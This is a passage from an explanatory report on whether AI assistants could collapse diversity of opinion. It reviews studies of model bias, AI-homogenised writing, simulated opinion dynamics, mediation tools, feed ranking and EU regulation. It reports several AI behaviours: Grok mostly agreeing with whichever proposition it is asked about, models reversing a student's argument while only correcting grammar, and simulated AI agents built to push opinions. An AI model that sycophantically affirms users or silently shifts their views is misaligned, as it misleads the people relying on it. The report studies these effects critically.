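Models are less alike on political questions than on metaphors. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election, using neutrally worded requests. It counts a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its responses fall into one category. GPT had one on 79 percent of the issues and DeepSeek on 46 percent, with the others in between. But GPT usually produced balanced text, while on 50 issues most of Grok's responses supported the proposition. No model mostly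 opposed any of the propositions. The propositions pointed in various political directions, so Grok tended to agree with the proposition as worded rather than lean left or right. If it does the same for users, supporters and opponents of European unification would each get support when they ask about their own side's proposal, and the two camps would continue to disagree.

The "majority-default collapse" in *Demographic Pluralism* concerns models' estimates of survey results, not the answers they give for themselves. The analysis by Wu and colleagues covers 2,088 survey questions and 131 countries, but it uses Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The researchers also read the model's probabilities at a "temperature" of 0.1, which exaggerates differences between likely and unlikely answers. If they applied it to the probabilities directly, a 60–40 split between two answers would appear as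 98–2. The model may well underrate minority answers at other settings too, but probably not by the same amount.

Sourati and colleagues cite a similar result for GPT-3.5, whose answers to questions about values varied far less over 1,000 runs than those of people from different cultures. One person who answered the same questionnaire 1,000 times would also vary less than 1,000 people, but the comparison is still relevant to a collapse of opinions because 1,000 users who ask the model for its view all get their answers from the same source.

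Training can also create a default where none existed. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used survey questions on which the majorities of two political or religious groups took opposite sides. On the religious questions, the model initially split its answers 52 to 48. After training on one group's answers, its default fell on one side in 89 percent of cases on the religious questions and 93 percent on the political ones. The model also became worse at adopting a perspective given in the request. This could happen without a developer intending it, because the people who rate a model's answers may share a point of view.

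### Writing, ideas and speech

In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike, by about 11 percent for writers who received a single idea. In a smaller experiment by Anderson and colleagues the same year, ideas from different ChatGPT users overlapped more, but each user's own ideas were about as varied as before, so users would have no reason to notice a loss of variety.

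Two groups' writing can become more alike because one group's writing changes. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI suggestions pushed the writing of Indian participants towards American styles. According to the review by Sourati and colleagues, polishing posts, articles and essays with language models makes it harder to predict the author's political affiliation, age or personality from the text. Readers might then listen to an opponent without realising that the writer is one, which could bring opposing sides closer together even if the AI had no position of its own.

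Convergence in style is weak evidence of convergence in opinion, but AI also affects the positions people take in writing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to a language model. Essays that remained neutral were nearly 70 percent more common with heavy use of the model. However, only 27 participants used it heavily, and they chose to do so. People with no firm view on money and happiness may be more inclined to let a model write the essay. Because only access was assigned at random, comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would be a fairer test of AI's effect.

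A second part of the study avoids this problem by having language models edit finished essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote about self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' revisions were large and mostly went in one direction, to a region of the embedding space that no student's essay occupied. Part of this shift is surely stylistic, because the models roughly doubled the amount of emotional language. But some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

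About 21 percent of the peer reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026 were AI-generated or heavily AI-edited, so AI-written judgments already count in at least one institution. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews had scores a full point higher on average and placed less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. Reviewers who delegate reviews to AI may be more lenient anyway, so the model may not have caused the whole difference.

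Speech has changed too, at least in its vocabulary. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues examined about 280,000 videos from academic YouTube channels and found that speakers used some of the words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", up to 51 percent more in the 18 months after its release. Some speakers were probably reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, and those who had adopted the words themselves did not necessarily adopt any opinions with them.

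Most of these studies measure people while they are using AI or shortly afterwards. It is unknown whether someone who has written with an assistant for five years still writes or reasons in a more standard way without it. Sourati and colleagues list the lack of longitudinal studies among the main gaps in the field.

### No direct measurement of populations

No panel or survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the spread of opinion on contested questions varies with AI use, or compared the number of opinion camps among heavy users with the number among other people. The third claim is therefore untested.

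The closest population-level result may come from a study of scientists. Qianyue Hao and colleagues compared research papers that used AI tools with papers that did not. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but the range of topics they collectively studied was nearly 5 percent smaller. The sample is very large, and the pattern of individual gains with a collective loss matches the story experiment. But the AI tools in this study include many kinds of machine learning besides language models. Scientists also choose topics partly because data are available, and those who work on the same topic can still disagree completely.

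*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which real groups discussed subjects such as immigration, gun control and Covid restrictions in 80 sessions, some with AI mediation. Each session covered the subject on which its participants differed most. As the title indicates, the outcome concerns who stays connected to whom. In both the averaging and the conformity models, contact makes camps easier to merge. An AI that makes opponents more pleasant to talk to could therefore contribute to a merger, or it might only make their disagreement friendlier.

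### Simulated groups

Researchers have used language models to simulate populations, in place of data on real ones. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) ran 50,000 group discussions on 50 controversial statements, including one on whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Three language models from Europe, the United States and China simulated the participants. In each of seven rounds, a simulated person exchanged a rating and a short explanation with an acquaintance and, in most conditions, also with an AI. Each simulated person remembered the last four exchanges.

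In mixed groups, a neutral AI that knew nothing about its user changed the final average by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, compared with discussions without AI. An AI that disagreed with its user and knew the user's profile changed it by 0.21 points. Among like-minded people, the neutral AI had a larger effect of 0.12 points, which Grisold and Schneider attribute to the AI interrupting an echo chamber. They suggest that regulators might require neutrality to guard against extreme views, but add that this could also reduce the diversity of views.

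Their measure, the absolute difference between two averages, could not detect a collapse. If half a group began at 2 and half at 4, and the AI brought everybody to 3, the average would stay the same and the measured effect would be zero. Random variation, however, always adds to the measured effect, because chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel out when their signs are ignored.

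*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that is more informative here because the paper reports whole distributions. In the simulation, 200 language-model agents with the profiles of real Reddit users discussed four topics for 50 rounds. In a second set of runs, 80 more agents argued consistently against the position that had been most common at the start. The table shows the final shares of simulated users who were for, unclear or against. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the effective number of categories, a statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues use for metaphors. It is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) for shares pᵢ, so two equal camps give 2 and a 90–10 split gives about 1.4.

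| Topic | Side the AI agents took | Without AI agents (for / unclear / against, %) | With AI agents (%) | Effective number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Against | 84.5 / 8 / 7.5 | 76 / 4 / 20 | 1.71 → 1.93 |
| Capitalism | Against | 89.4 / 8.5 / 2 | 58.8 / 6 / 35.2 | 1.47 → 2.34 |
| Feminism | Against | 79.5 / 20.5 / 0 | 75.5 / 24 / 0.5 | 1.66 → 1.79 |
| Brexit | For | 8 / 81 / 11 | 29.5 / 69.5 / 1 | 1.85 → 1.93 |

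By this statistic, the AI agents made opinion more varied on all four topics, largely because they were designed to always oppose the initial majority. A model that repeated the most popular answer would presumably have made opinion less varied. On Brexit, the effective number rose even though the share of opponents fell from 11 percent to 1 percent, so a single measure of diversity can rise while one camp nearly disappears.

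The reach of AI agents mattered more than their number. Twenty AI agents in a population of 200 had no detectable effect on the abortion debate. In a separate run with 50 simulated users and one AI agent, opposition rose from 10 percent when nobody saw the agent's posts to 43 percent when everybody did.

### What simulated people cannot show

Language models are a poor substitute for people on this question. If their outputs are less varied than human opinions, a population made of them starts with some of the uniformity that the simulation is supposed to explain. The runs without AI agents show signs of this. In those runs, nobody in the feminism debate ended up against, and the most common initial position on Brexit shrank to 11 percent. Probine and colleagues found that simulated people also have very little stubbornness.

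He and colleagues checked their agents against the real Reddit users. The agents' stances matched the assigned ones fairly well, with an accuracy score of 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.39 without the profiles, and the stances changed over time in a roughly realistic way. This supports using the agents to imitate how people post, but it does not test how people respond when 80 machines argue with them, because the Reddit data contain no such event. Simulated opponents of Brexit also don't have to face their neighbours after changing sides, and they don't vote.

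Simulations can still help identify which conditions might matter, and Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test in experiments with people. If a hypothesis fails even among such pliable simulated agents, it would be reasonable to drop it first.

### A study that could detect collapse

To detect a collapse of opinions, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and ask them the same contested questions every few months. A scale from 0 to 100 would be better than one from 0 to 10, because two camps at 4.75 and 5.25 on the shorter scale would both be recorded as 5. The researchers would also have to publish the full distribution of answers each time and decide in advance how small a group can be and still count as a camp.

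Counting peaks by eye is unreliable, but there are formal tests. In 1981 the statistician Bernard Silverman proposed one that draws a smooth curve through the data and finds the least smoothing that leaves only one peak. If opinion is split into two real camps, this takes a lot of smoothing. The test then draws many artificial samples from the one-peaked curve and records how often they need at least as much smoothing. If they rarely do, the second peak is unlikely to be due to chance.

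The test can provide evidence of two peaks, but a negative result may only mean that the sample was too small. Suppose two equal camps are three standard deviations apart, and a researcher compares the number of people in a band half a standard deviation wide at the valley with the number in an equal band at one peak. The researcher needs about 1,100 respondents for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the camps are 2.5 standard deviations apart, the researcher needs about 10,000 for the same chance.

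Asking people the same question several times helps to show whether camps have merged or are only blurred by survey error. When everybody in the earlier example has moved 0.8 of the way to one point, the camps are 0.10 apart and each has a real standard deviation of 0.02. Random variation of 0.05 hides the gap, so the distribution has one peak. If that variation is survey error, averaging four independent answers from each person cuts it to 0.025. The camps are then about three standard deviations apart, and both peaks reappear. If the variation is a lasting difference in what people think, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the single peak is genuine.

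Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would mislead in two ways. The groups differ in age, education and probably in how firmly they hold their views. Non-users also hear from users, so an AI could influence both groups and leave no difference between them. A better study would take whole communities with few links to one another, such as towns or universities, and randomly assign some to use AI and others not to. Each community would provide one distribution of opinions, so the number of communities would matter more than the number of respondents in each.

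Developers could test whether AI changes people's opinions by releasing a new model to some communities a few months before others, in random order, since withholding AI from entire towns is hardly practical now and secretly changing its political answers would be hard to defend. Researchers would ask the model the survey questions many times before and after each release to measure its position. Suppose its position changes on European unification but not on abortion. An election or a war would affect early and late communities alike, and a general effect of better software would appear on both questions. If residents' opinions shifted toward the model's new position only on European unification and only in the early communities, the shift would be difficult to explain without the AI.

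Respondents would have to answer for themselves, and after the pilot by Schaeffer and colleagues we can no longer safely assume that they do. If 40 percent of people let an assistant fill in the survey and it always chooses the midpoint, the results will show a large new peak in the centre even though nobody has changed their mind. Interviewing people in person would avoid this, and adding a secret ballot would show whether they had changed their views or just learned what to say.

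Finally, the study would have to continue after the model's position changed again. If the second camp reappeared within a few months, its members had kept their innate opinions. If it did not, either those opinions had changed or people were conforming to a majority that the AI had helped create. Tracking people who moved to a town where the old view was still common could help distinguish these two explanations, since conformists would probably adopt it again.

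## Mechanisms that could preserve several opinions

A study like that would take years, and people who want to protect minority opinions may not want to wait. In the meantime, they can use the models to assess proposed protections, because each one changes a particular quantity, such as people's stubbornness, the contact between camps or the position an AI pulls towards. Some popular proposals change quantities that have little effect on the number of camps.

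### Deciding before asking

The simplest protection is to form a view before consulting an AI. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, this raises stubbornness, which sets the minimum gap between two camps. The evidence for it comes from practical decisions rather than politics. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose ingredients for healthier meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, while others had to wait for its advice or ask for it. Such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so probably few would choose to work this way.

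Anchors also protect against tipping. In the example of two communities under a common push, the second community switched sides when the push passed about 0.17. If members of each community also lean towards their own option with a strength of 0.1, the threshold rises to about 0.27. If the strength is above about 0.37, the second community returns to its old opinion once the AI stops favouring the other option.

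None of this helps if an AI shaped the anchor, as in predictive loops. Stubbornness also makes mistakes harder to correct, for example when somebody decides that a vaccine causes an illness before looking at the evidence.

People also need sources of information that don't pass through the AI. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues let the assistant filter a share φ of what its user learns about the world. The user then learns from circumstances at the rate l(1 − φ) instead of l, and the assistant's pull grows from p to p + φl. With the default values, the user lags behind changing circumstances by 40 steps when φ = 0, 90 when φ = 0.5 and 490 when φ = 0.9.

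Combining this filter with the paper's developer-defined values shows what it does to two camps. For two groups whose circumstances favour +1 and −1, and a developer whose values are at 0, the resting points are

± l(1 − φ) / (l(1 − φ) + (p + φl)c / (q + c))

where c is again the rate at which the assistant drifts towards the developer's values. The groups settle at ±0.5 without a filter, ±0.29 with φ = 0.5 and ±0.06 with φ = 0.9. The earlier limit of ±0.33, which no developer could get past, disappears as φ approaches 1. Independent sources are therefore at least as important as firm opinions, though they are hard to recognize. A newspaper, a teacher and a cousin are not three sources if all of them asked the same assistant.

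### Communities that keep their distance

Camps also last longer if they hear less from each other. With a stubbornness of 0.3 and an AI that preserves four fifths of every opinion, two camps that ignore each other settle 0.34 apart, compared with 0.27 if each gives the other a tenth of its attention. Tomašev and colleagues add bounded confidence to their model and suggest that the resulting clusters could stay stable even under strong outside pressure.

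Isolation gives limited protection, because the AI can reach communities that are cut off from each other. In the tipping example, even a completely isolated community switches when the push passes 0.27. In the feedback example, an assistant that gave each user an answer that was half personal and half common to all users brought two camps with no contact to within 0.09 of each other.

Influential members are another weak point. Tomašev and colleagues consider a population in which 10 percent of people depend on assistants with outdated pictures of them. In a random network, the whole population becomes about 10 percent worse at keeping up with change. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the damage is much greater if those people are the hubs. By the paper's equation, it would be five times as great if they held half of all the influence. The opinions of a church or trade union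 whose members rarely talk to outsiders could still shift with an AI's if its leaders all consult that AI.

Separation increases polarization. Without any AI, separate camps with a stubbornness of 0.3 remain 0.5 apart, while camps that mix fully end up 0.15 apart. Separation also doesn't help dissenters inside a camp, who hear mainly from its majority. Temporary separation, in which groups work out their positions alone before they meet, would keep some of the benefit with less polarization. It resembles Zollman's transient diversity.

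### Competing AIs

Several AIs with different positions preserve two camps only if each camp uses a different AI. Suppose one AI is at 0.25 and another at 0.75, and the camps are separate, with the same stubbornness and preserved share as before. If both camps use both AIs equally, the gap falls to 0.34, as it would with a single AI. If three quarters of each camp use the nearer AI, the gap is 0.42. The gap remains at 0.5 only if everybody uses the nearer AI.

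Competition may also push the AIs together. The economist Harold Hotelling showed in 1929 that two shops competing for customers along a street both have reason to move towards the middle. The same can hold for two AIs if everyone uses the one closest to their own opinion. Each AI starts with half the market. If the lower one moves from 0.25 to 0.5, it keeps its own users and gains about a tenth of the other's, for a market share of 55 percent. Its rival then has a reason to move too. An AI that moved this far might lose users who dislike its new answers, but someone who mainly wants help with spreadsheets is unlikely to switch because of its answers about European unification.

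Shared training data can make AIs' opinions converge even if nobody intends it. If each new version of two AIs takes a tenth of its position from the other's output, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth with every version and falls to about a third of its original size after five. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that overlapping internet data may already explain why models from different families have similar editing biases.

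Models differ on some questions. Maarten Buyl and colleagues had language models describe several thousand historical figures, and the models' judgments varied with the language of the request and the region where the developer was based. This is some evidence that AIs from different countries could preserve differences of opinion between countries, but it gives less reason to expect that minority opinions within a country would survive. If groups with different opinions each chose an AI that agreed with them, each group's AI would also repeat the group's errors back to it.

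### Models that represent more than one view

In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways a single model could represent several opinions. An Overton model presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable model adopts a viewpoint on request, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a target population do.

Asked repeatedly about European unification, a distributional model would answer around 0.25 half the time and around 0.75 the other half. A person who averages many of these answers is pulled toward 0.5 just as strongly as by a model that always gives that answer, so the gap between the two camps shrinks just as much. A distributional model does help preserve minority opinions when later models are trained on its output. In the earlier example of such training, a model that reproduced the shares exactly would keep the minority at 45 percent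 instead of letting it almost disappear.

Current models still make sizable errors when they estimate how opinions are distributed in a population. Wu and colleagues' *Demographic Pluralism* proposes a way to estimate the distribution of answers to a question without any survey answers to that question. The method always divides people by age and gender, and a language model chooses which other characteristics matter for the question, such as religion or education. The method then uses public statistics to form demographic groups, writes several perspectives for each group, makes a prediction for each perspective, and averages the predictions. The paper measures error with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the estimated and real distributions are identical. Across four models and two sets of questions, the method's error was 8.4 to 26.4 percent lower than that of Modular Pluralism,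 an earlier method that represents broad communities without variation inside them.

On the full set of questions, the error was still 0.27 to 0.29. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, that is about the distance between a real split of 55–45 and an estimate of 84–16. The method did slightly better when every group had equal weight than when larger groups counted for more, because its errors were greater for the larger groups. This does not show how much say a small group should have. Training on real survey answers gave a clearly lower error with one of the four models (0.22 compared with 0.29) but a higher error with the other three. None of these tests measured how the answers affect people who read them.

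An Overton model keeps minority arguments in circulation, so a position can't vanish just because nobody proposes it. However, it shows both camps the same arguments, and people who hear two opposing AIs can end up with more similar opinions, as in the example built from the conspiracy experiments. The developer also has to decide which answers are reasonable, and may exclude real minorities by setting the range too narrowly or include false claims by setting it too widely.

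Steerable models come closer to preserving the gap, because each camp can ask for its own side's best case. But most people probably keep the default. In the running example, with the default at 0.5, the gap is 0.34 if nobody steers the AI to their own camp's position, 0.36 if a tenth of each camp does, and 0.5 if everybody does. As with flattery, users who steer the AI may also never hear what is wrong with their position.

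*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets several simulated people discuss a task before it returns an answer. Users decide who takes part, who hears whom and how the simulated people should combine each other's views, and the software can base them on a representative survey of Americans. In three randomized experiments, online participants from the intended audience preferred the output of simulated focus groups to a model's direct answer in 75 percent of trials. The paper presents the software as a supplement to human deliberation. The experiments also show that representing an audience better makes a message more appealing to it, which would be just as useful to somebody trying to win that audience over.

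### Values that vary or adapt

Developers could also change the values they train into their models. If an assistant's built-in values are at 0, the two groups above settle at ±0.5. If those values are instead +0.5 for one group and −0.5 for the other, the groups settle at ±0.75. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a constitution, a document of principles for training a model, could vary its principles by context. It could also set boundaries instead of a single target. An assistant that discourages only positions below 0.1 or above 0.9 would put almost no pressure on camps at 0.25 and 0.75.

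If an assistant's values vary by context, the choice of contexts determines whose opinions are protected. An assistant that is secular in one country and religious in another preserves the difference between the countries, but it may pull the minority in each towards the local majority. Public participation doesn't remove the problem either. In the 2024 project Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public helped write the principles for a model, which then showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on standard benchmarks. This made the source of the values more democratic, but the model still had one set of values for everybody.

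Adaptive alignment is meant to prevent lock-in. In the version that Tomašev and colleagues propose, the assistant's pull weakens when its user's values no longer suit the user's circumstances. If the distance between the two stays at d, the pull settles at

p = p₀ / (1 + ηd²/κ)

where p₀ is the normal pull, η is how strongly the assistant responds to the distance, and κ is how quickly its pull returns to normal. With η = κ and d = 1, the pull is half its normal strength. In a simulation of a sudden change, this was not enough on its own. The assistant's picture of its user was still out of date, so it pulled the user back later. Having the assistant also learn faster about its user largely prevented the relapse.

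Faster learning would also help keep the two camps apart. If the assistant updates its picture of each user four times as quickly (q = 0.4 instead of 0.1), the groups settle at ±0.71 instead of ±0.5, because that picture stays closer to the user than to the developer's values. The paper warns that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth. A more basic difficulty is that the assistant can't observe which values suit a person's circumstances and would have to rely on indirect signals. If a developer judged every user by the same signals, such as income or reported happiness, adaptation could itself push people towards one way of life.

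### Mediators that look for common ground

Some AI tools are designed to produce agreement. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to revise it.

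The developers tested the system with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards.

There is good evidence that the system does not simply side with the majority. Its first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, and its revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight. Two camps can also endorse the same statement without giving up their opinions. For example, supporters and opponents of European unification might both accept that any transfer of powers should require a referendum.

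But people did change their minds to some extent, and on certain topics separate groups moved in the same direction. The better arguments may have persuaded them, or the mediator may favor certain views. Comparing these groups with groups assigned to several other mediators would help distinguish the two explanations. The published summary describes less division, which is contraction, but doesn't give the number of camps.

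Whether several opinions survive depends largely on how the system combines preferences. Suppose seven people give a one-sided statement 9 points out of 10 and a compromise 6, while three opponents give the one-sided statement 1 and the compromise 5. The one-sided statement has the higher average, 6.6 compared with 5.7, and it also wins a majority vote. A rule that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied person would choose the compromise. Tessler and colleagues say designers could use the rule to deliberately amplify minorities. They prefer rankings to points partly because people can exaggerate points to gain influence.

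Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that optimizes for it may undermine people's freedom to reason together. An alternative is to publish the disagreement. Pol.is, an online tool, has people vote on one another's statements and groups them by how they voted. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this with distilling a single statement, and cites work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion. With ten statements, a view held by 30 percent of people would get about three. The minority stays visible, but the group still has to make a decision.

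People also have to want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An agreement among those who do join may therefore leave out the views of a group that stayed away. *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives to save people time, but if these are no more stubborn than the simulated people that Probine and colleagues tested, they would probably concede too easily.

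### Ranking posts by who approves

Bridging-based ranking applies a similar idea to social media by promoting posts that people from different groups approve of. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) tested it with about 1,500 people in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, nearly 500 participants first reacted to short posts on political and social topics. Around 1,000 others then reported their beliefs before and after seeing feeds that different algorithms had compiled from those posts.

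Personalized ranking by engagement produced more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other algorithm tested, although participants liked the posts it chose. "Intelligence-based" ranking selects posts likely to make the group more accurate. The results only partly supported the hypotheses that it improves accuracy and that bridging promotes consensus. The effects varied considerably by topic. Participants saw one artificial feed, so the experiment can't show what months of such ranking would do.

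In a longer field experiment by Jonathan Stray and colleagues, nearly 10,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible* that all five alternative algorithms reduced affective polarization (dislike of the other side), but only two did so significantly. Bridging combined with less toxic content reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news from ideologically diverse sources reduced it by 0.044. These effects are small, although the researchers compare them to about two and a half years of the historical increase in affective polarization. They also measure feelings about opponents, which can improve without any change in opinions. The result for news is encouraging for anyone worried about collapse, because it suggests that people can become less hostile without a feed that selects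 for agreement.

Bridging could reduce dissent if it rewards moderate opinions. Suppose a camp's approval of a post falls with the post's distance from the camp's opinion, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the algorithm multiplies the approval of the camps at 0.25 and 0.75. A post at 0.5 then scores nearly five times as high as a typical post from either camp. The feed fills with centrist posts and acts like an AI with a neutral point of 0.5. If people instead approve of posts for being clear or well sourced, the algorithm could promote the best arguments of both camps. Designers could check this by counting the promoted posts that defend each side.

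Platforms may not want to give up engagement ranking, since it is good for business. In the field experiment, engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that Burton and his colleagues think regulation may be necessary.

### What developers test and promise

Developers have focused on political neutrality. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. It reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than earlier models and that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to users showed signs of political bias. A month later, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same help from opposing sides. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed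 in 94 percent of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 percent and GPT-5 in 89 percent. Both companies used language models to grade the answers, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

A neutral AI does not shift the average opinion, but it can still pull opinions closer together. In the linear model, an AI whose neutral point is exactly the population's average still narrows the gap between the camps from 0.5 to 0.34. Anthropic's paired requests are more relevant because they measure whether each camp can get equally good help with its own case. A test for narrowing would give a model many texts from both camps to edit, then check whether the two sets are still as far apart.

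Outside audits can find problems that a company's tests miss, such as editing biases that a model's stated opinions don't reveal. But auditors depend on what companies disclose. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's bias to its source only because X had published the instructions it gave Grok. An audit is also out of date as soon as the operator changes the model or adds a line to the prompt.

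Policies on persuasion mostly target deliberate misuse. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, and left the subject to other policies, including restrictions on political campaigning. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. Neither approach is designed for an assistant that slightly favors one view without anyone misusing it. These policies are also largely voluntary, so a company can change them when its leadership or its government changes.

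### What European law covers

The two main European laws on the subject are the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages since then, though Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as not yet in force. Since February 2025, it has banned manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that slightly strengthens one side's case in millions of letters probably falls outside this ban.

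Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how they train and test them. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether this includes testing for directional bias in edited text. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The researchers doubt that biased edits would count as a systemic risk. This may be slightly too pessimistic, because the voluntary code of practice for these providers lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, but unintended bias is hard to describe as manipulation.

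The Act also classes as high-risk any AI system intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. A general assistant or a tool for improving posts is not intended to do this, even if it has that effect. The duties for high-risk systems have not started either. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

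Disclosure duties have applied since August 2026, but they do not cover most political writing. Organizations that use AI to publish text on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A private citizen's AI-edited post therefore usually needs no label. A label might not help much anyway, since in the transparency experiment a warning of persuasive intent reduced persuasion but an AI label did not. The law does not generally require such a warning, and the warning would not fit an assistant with an unintended bias.

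The DSA covers a broader range of harms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues think that biased editing could harm civic discourse, but that courts might require proof of a causal link, which nobody has yet. The law applies more clearly to features inside a large platform, such as "Explain this post", than to a separate chatbot, which must first qualify as a platform or search engine.

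Enforcement is uncertain too. The EU fined X €120 million in its first decision on breaches of the DSA, but platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body for researchers' access to data. Without such access, the proof that courts might require will be difficult to obtain.

Neither law limits how much of a population's opinion one system may influence. German broadcasting law comes closer. It presumes that a company has a dominant influence on opinion if its channels have an average audience share of 30 percent over a year, and restricts the company's expansion. A similar rule for AI would be based on reach, so it would apply even to an accurate and neutral assistant. Regulators would first have to decide what to count, since a million requests for recipes matter less than a thousand about a referendum. They would also have to treat several products built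 on one model as a single source, or companies could easily avoid the rule.

### The mechanisms compared

The table sets each mechanism against the three ways an AI could reduce the number of camps. The entries follow from the models, and most lack direct evidence from human populations.

| Mechanism | Constant pull | Feedback | Tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own views and independent sources | Raise the minimum gap between camps | Help until the AI shapes the views and sources themselves | Raise the threshold; strong anchors let a lost camp return |
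| Distance between communities | Prevents merging through contact, at the price of polarization | Little help if both communities get the same answers | Raises the threshold, but only up to a limit |
| Competing AIs | Preserve the gap only if each camp uses its own | Fail if the AIs learn from shared data | Opposite pushes cancel, or strengthen each camp if the camps use different AIs |
| Overton models | Both camps may still move towards the middle | Keep minority arguments in circulation | Reduce a one-sided push |
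| Steerable models | Preserve the gap among people who steer them | Can hold users to their old views | Strengthen each camp, if people use them |
| Distributional models | Same pull as their average answer | Keep the minority's share of the training data | Avoid overstating the majority, though people may still follow it |
| Context-dependent or adaptive values | Replace one neutral point with several, or weaken the pull | Faster learning about users limits the developer's pull | Help if the push differs between camps |
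| Mediation | Brings opinions closer; publishing several statements keeps minorities visible | Safer if the original opinions stay on record | Could make a majority look larger than it is |
| Bridging-based ranking | May add a pull towards the middle | Could narrow future training data | More contact may lower the threshold |
| Neutrality tests and audits | Detect a shift, but usually not contraction | Need repeating for every new model | Could reveal a push before it reaches the threshold |
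| Disclosure | AI labels do little; warnings of persuasive intent do more | Labels could help developers exclude AI text from training data | Could expose AI accounts that pose as people |
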